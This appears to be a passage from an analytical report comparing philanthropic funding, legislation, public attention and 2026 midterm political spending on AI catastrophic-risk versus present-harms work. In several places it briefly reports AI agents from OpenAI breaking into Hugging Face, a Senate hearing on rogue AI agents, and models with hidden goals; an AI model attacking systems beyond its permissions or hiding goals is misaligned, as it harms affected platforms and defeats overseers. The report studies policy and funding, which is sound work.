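| 10% | $40 billion | $2 billion | 41% |

Even in the bottom row, the next dollar keeps two fifths of its value, or 64% on the square-root curve. A donor who considers catastrophic risk ten times as good a cause as the alternatives would still prefer it, but one who considers the two agendas about equal might not.

New money for present harms would have a larger effect because that field is smaller. If each agenda received another $2 billion a year, annual commitments to present harms would rise from $140 million to $2.14 billion. The funding ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 1.6:1, and present harms would lose most of the advantage they now get from being neglected.

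None of this money is certain. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny, and Chen raises a similar worry by asking about an 80% fall in their value. If no new money and $2 billion a year are equally likely, the next dollar keeps 71% of its current value on average. Using the average inflow of $1 billion would give 58%, which is too low because a dollar would be especially valuable if the new money never came.

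### Can the field use the money?

Room for more funding is the amount an organisation or field could use effectively on top of what it already expects to receive. A nonprofit that expects $2.5 million and has good plans for $4 million has $1.5 million of room. The next dollar it receives may achieve a lot, but any dollar after that $1.5 million may achieve very little.

The evidence on what another dollar would do for catastrophic-risk work is mixed. The gaps Coefficient sees in the field suggest that much useful work remains, but existing organisations can't do it all with more money alone. Coefficient itself is short of staff, and Berger told Semafor that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep theirs.

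A shortage of people can make the next dollar much less useful than the average. Say that a field employs 1,000 researchers at a cost of $500,000 each, or $500 million in total. Funding doubles, but recruiters can find only 200 more people who are good enough, and the rest of the money goes into higher pay and computing. The field now spends about $830,000 per researcher, but each additional researcher has cost $2.5 million. (All these figures are invented.)

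Leicht argues in *The Flood* that too much money might even do harm in American AI policy. He writes that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use the money that newly rich AI employees may soon offer, and that most of these groups have committed to the same strategy. If donors give them more than they can use well, the spending could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives, which is a case for paying start-up costs early. Leicht disagrees with the existing groups about a recent bill. His argument also covers only policy work, so it is little evidence of whether technical researchers could use more money.

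Berger concludes in the Asterisk discussion that donors with money available now should spend it faster, because they can fill cheap gaps that may be gone later and help build organisations that can use the next wave of funding. Asterisk receives funding from Coefficient, and Berger has an interest in recruiting donors, but his advice follows from the model if funding is about to rise.

Reich thinks donors will struggle to do this well. In his experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two. Coefficient has about 180 employees, more than Berger would have predicted ten years ago. Reich suggested giving more to universities, which could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, doubted this would work for new universities,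 since student numbers are falling. A research centre at an existing university wouldn't have that problem, but it would still need qualified supervisors.

For present harms, the same question has hardly been tested. Neither Leicht nor Berger estimates how many good proposals on biased lending or wrongful arrest go unfunded. Humanity AI's $10 million open call, which can support between 10 and 133 projects under its limits on grant size, could provide some evidence. If 500 groups apply and reviewers consider 200 of the applications excellent, the field has a lot of room for more funding. If reviewers struggle to find 20 good ones, the next dollar may do more by supporting people who could write better applications. Even a full count of applications would miss much of the academic work on bias, because the call's rules exclude it.

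### Measuring the next dollar directly

In global health, the good done by the next dollar can be measured directly. Saving a life through malaria prevention costs about $5,000, a figure Freiman uses. If new donors paid for the cheapest programmes and saving the next life then cost $15,000, the next dollar would do a third as much good. Funding would have to reach three times its original level for this to happen on the logarithmic curve, and nine times on the square-root curve. Researchers could tell which curve was closer to the truth by measuring the cost of saving a life before and after funding increased.

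Neither AI agenda has a unit as simple as a life saved, but funders could still learn a lot from the proposals they rank. Suppose the best proposal a catastrophic-risk fund rejected would have done 11 units of good per $1 million, and the best one a present-harms fund rejected would have done 6. The next dollar would then do more good at the catastrophic-risk fund, however large its budget is. A donor who gives present harms twice as much weight would score the present-harms proposal at 12 and choose that fund instead.

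The two funds would have to score proposals on the same scale. Currently, a proposal that gets 9 out of 10 from one panel might get a 5 from the other. One way to compare their scoring is to give both panels the same proposals, including some for auditing work that serves both agendas. Rankings also can't include projects that nobody has proposed, which matters because the field's largest funder has trouble finding founders.

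Another approach is to follow the proposals just above and just below a fund's cut-off. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a difference in what they achieve is probably due to the money. Suppose a fund spends $8 million on the 40 projects just above the line, and they complete 30 useful audits. The 40 projects just below it find money elsewhere or work with less, and complete 18. Dividing $8 million by 30 gives $267,000 per audit, but the grants caused only 12 extra audits, at $667,000 each. A donor who wants to move the cut-off needs the second figure.

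The results of past grants are harder to interpret when a few successes account for most of the benefit. Berger told Asterisk's audience that Coefficient often works this way, with perhaps 1% of its bets producing the value of a whole portfolio. If each grant independently has a 1% chance of being that successful, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 grants will be. A donor who saw no successes among those 50 could easily conclude that the approach had failed, while one who saw a single success could overestimate the approach just as badly.

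Redwood Research might be one of the successes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the attack. Berger told Semafor that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy. That supports Coefficient's early decision to fund Redwood, but it doesn't show what another $10 million would do there now, after a $36 million grant in November 2025. To find out, a donor would have to ask what Redwood would do with the extra money and whether another funder would otherwise provide it.

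## Public attention, lawmaking and political spending as other measures

Even complete grant data would leave out some of what helps each agenda. Legislators can make companies pay for prevention, and public concern can change what companies do before anyone passes a law. An agenda's level of funding may therefore differ widely from the level of attention it gets.

For years the two AI agendas seemed to fit this pattern. Campos and Schiff write that, for a field that deals with an emerging technology, AI ethics has had "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention. Governments and companies very often include long sections on ethics in their AI strategies, and some employers have created jobs in responsible AI. Campos and Schiff describe the movement against extreme risks as an elite project on a technical subject that the public cared about relatively little. Yet in the earlier illustration,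 catastrophic risk gets about ten times as much dedicated grant money as present harms, so policy attention evidently didn't bring AI ethics comparable funding.

That attention may also have had less practical effect than it suggests, because a minister can promise fair algorithms in a strategy without hiring anyone to check them. Such documents are also hard to count towards one agenda or the other, because many cover both. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations, has a separate category for documents that combine current problems with longer-term ones, such as autonomous weapons and AI's interference in elections.

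### What legislators have worked on

Laws are better evidence than strategies because at least some require someone to act. American states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). California passed 20 of the 150, Texas 12 and New York 10.

Stanford HAI doesn't divide the 150 laws by subject, but most of the state laws it describes deal with present harms. Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans the sale of users' health data. California requires companion chatbots to have safety procedures for users who mention suicide. Other laws deal with deepfakes, discrimination and labels for AI-generated images. The clearest exception is California's SB 53, which applies to companies that develop large AI models. The report's editors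 chose which laws to highlight, so we can't use these examples to estimate the share of laws on each agenda.

Congressional hearings are harder to assign to either present harms or catastrophic risk. Between 2017 and 2025, 283 witnesses appeared at AI hearings in the House of Representatives. Of these, 38 (13%) spoke at hearings on users' risks and rights or on privacy and legal questions, the categories closest to present harms. Another 60 spoke on general AI governance and 49 on national security. There is no category for catastrophic risk, which could come up under either governance or national security, and governance hearings could also cover discrimination.

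A witness count also does not distinguish supporters of regulation from opponents. An executive who testifies that a rule on hiring software would be too expensive counts the same as an applicant whom the software rejected. Industry's share of witnesses across both chambers rose from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the current one, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%.

### Rules for employers and rules for AI developers

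Start dates give a different picture from the number of laws. The table compares some of the main laws on each agenda.

| Law | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | Some uses of predictive policing and emotion recognition | In effect since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Risk assessment and disclosure by developers | In effect since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Systems for decisions such as hiring and lending, among others | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
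| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care | Signed in May 2024; main duties postponed to mid-2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers at large AI developers | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act's broadest protections for job applicants and borrowers will therefore start at least 28 months after its duties for developers of general-purpose models.

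Colorado's law was among the first state laws to target algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 legislators tried to narrow it but did not finish, so they postponed its main deadlines. For at least two years after the governor signed it, a count of laws could include it as protection against biased hiring even though employers did not have to meet its main requirements.

SB 53, like Illinois' SB 315, covers developers of the most advanced models. It mainly requires disclosure. Companies must publish their safety protocols and report incidents, which may help regulators notice a danger, but a published protocol can still be weak. Colorado's law addresses the harm it is meant to prevent more directly, because it applies to the companies that make decisions about people.

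### Why a count of laws can mislead

Some laws in the count limit regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act restricts the state's power to regulate people's use of computers and AI, but it counts the same as Utah's chatbot law. Stanford HAI's count of 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025 also includes President Trump's order telling agencies to remove rules they had made under his predecessor's AI policy.

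AI laws also vary in scope. Early versions of Texas' Responsible AI Governance Act would have imposed broad duties on private companies, but legislators removed most of them before passing it. Stanford HAI also warns that it counts a large bill with many AI provisions only once. Its state tracker includes only laws whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it could omit a law on "automated hiring tools", as well as all the older civil-rights law that applies to software.

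Penalties and enforcement staff can matter more than any of this. Suppose an employer would spend $20,000 a year to test its hiring software, and the fine for not testing is $100,000 (both figures are invented). If a regulator has enough staff to catch 5% of violators each year, the expected fine is $5,000, so breaking the law is cheaper. If the regulator can catch 30%, the expected fine is $30,000, and testing is cheaper. If 5,000 employers then started testing, they would spend $100 million a year on it. Humanity AI has pledged the same amount per year on average, but a tally of grants would not include the employers' spending.

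A law can also lose force after it passes. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. The order left states free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI, so a state law on companion chatbots for children is probably safer from challenge than one on biased lending or on the most advanced models.

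### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics think concern about catastrophic risk takes attention from present harms even when it takes no funding from work on them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The UK House of Lords has likewise argued that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

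Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

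Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

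| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are increases. The sixth, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study, is what the distraction claim predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed significance, and only the 0.18-point increase in the first study was still clearly significant. The larger third study also didn't reproduce the fall.

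This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, but not against a small one. Judging by its p-value, the third study's estimate for impact has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is compatible with a fall of almost 0.2 points. The participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read, so the public was more concerned about present harms, at least in 2024.

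A much smaller survey, of 82 people, had similar results. Respondents who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and were somewhat more supportive of policies against it. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47, and a modest distraction effect could easily have gone undetected.

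Neither study tells us much about legislators or donors. A survey respondent can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a committee chair who spends a day on rogue AI can't spend the same day on biased hiring. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, which is very different from years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

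Researchers could study legislators by looking at which hearings a committee drops when it adds new ones. Suppose a committee has time for 20 hearings a year and adds three on catastrophic risk. If it makes room by dropping three on farm subsidies, hearings on present AI harms are unaffected, but if it drops three on algorithmic discrimination, the critics are right about that committee, even if its members would say otherwise in a survey.

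### The surge of concern in late 2026

Catastrophic risk got much more attention after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about human extinction. The blogger thezvi, who favours stronger action on AI risk, quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

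Members of Congress responded too. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, told a reporter that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn, about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour. One observer thought all the senators wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers, but he was clearly delighted by the hearing and may have judged it too favourably.

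Even after this surge, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime. Polls taken around the November midterm elections suggest that AI mattered to more people by then. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

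Much of this concern belongs to neither agenda. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Earlier CBS News polling linked this opposition to effects on the environment and local resources. In Shor's polling, 80% expected widespread job losses from AI, while 64% saw a possible threat to survival. A voter who wants to stop a data centre because of its water use may not be worried about extinction or biased lending. An organisation that helps wrongly rejected borrowers may have gained very little from the surge.

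### Safety groups and the industry in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future supports light federal regulation, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

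The two sides spent similar amounts. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives a lower figure of $48 million for the safety side. That total dates from mid-October, three weeks before the election, and includes individual donors as well as groups.

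These totals don't cleanly separate safety advocates from the industry, because the head of a leading AI company helps to fund Public First. They also leave out a lot of money from technology investors. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Adding all $116 million to the industry's side would count some of Leading the Future's money twice and treat every donation to a Republican as a donation against AI regulation.

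The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost.

Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 congressional races, with two still undecided when the report appeared, while those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

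Support from a super PAC doesn't guarantee that a candidate will back its funders' positions either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

This spending is also hard to assign to one AI agenda. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, but also Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Counting its $63 million as catastrophic-risk spending would raise the ratio of catastrophic-risk to present-harms funding in the earlier illustrative grant totals from 10 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Counting it as present-harms spending would cut the ratio to about 5 to 1. The second option goes too far, since many of Public First's donors are mainly worried about catastrophe, but a legislator they helped elect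 may still do more for rejected job applicants than a typical research grant would.

### How attention and money affect each other

Public attention can replace money when it leads to a law that somebody enforces, as in the example of the 5,000 employers. It is a worse substitute for research. Senators can't find out in a hearing whether a model has hidden goals, and public anger about data centres doesn't fund an examination of a bank's lending records.

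Some evidence suggests that attention attracts money. Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance, an AI safety group with support from technology workers, has raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism, told her that he began giving to candidates after seeing Leading the Future raise money early and campaign. He feared that politicians would otherwise be too frightened to speak. The other side's spending, not just the risk, prompted him to give.

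Spending also provoked opposition on the industry's side. Leading the Future's part in defeating Bores angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it. The group spent $8 million against Bores and may have lost three times as much in donations as a result. Safety advocates face opposition too. Curi reports that allies of President Trump have begun a new campaign against Anthropic and advocates connected with effective altruism.

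When two sides spend to cancel each other out, doubling both budgets may change very little. Equal budgets also don't give them equal chances of success. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. A new law also has to pass the House and avoid a presidential veto. NDTV Profit points out that this makes it much easier to block or weaken a bill than to pass one. Gebru and her co-authors face the same obstacle as Public First.

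More attention to a risk can make a donor's next dollar more or less useful. It lowers the value of a campaign to tell legislators about a risk they already know about, but it can raise the value of helping them write a bill. Suppose an adviser who costs $200,000 a year gets 20 meetings with congressional offices in a quiet year and 100 when lawmakers are worried (invented figures). The cost per meeting falls from $10,000 to $2,000. A donor using the usual formula might see the attention as a sign that the problem is no longer neglected and give less, even though each dollar would pay for five times as many meetings.
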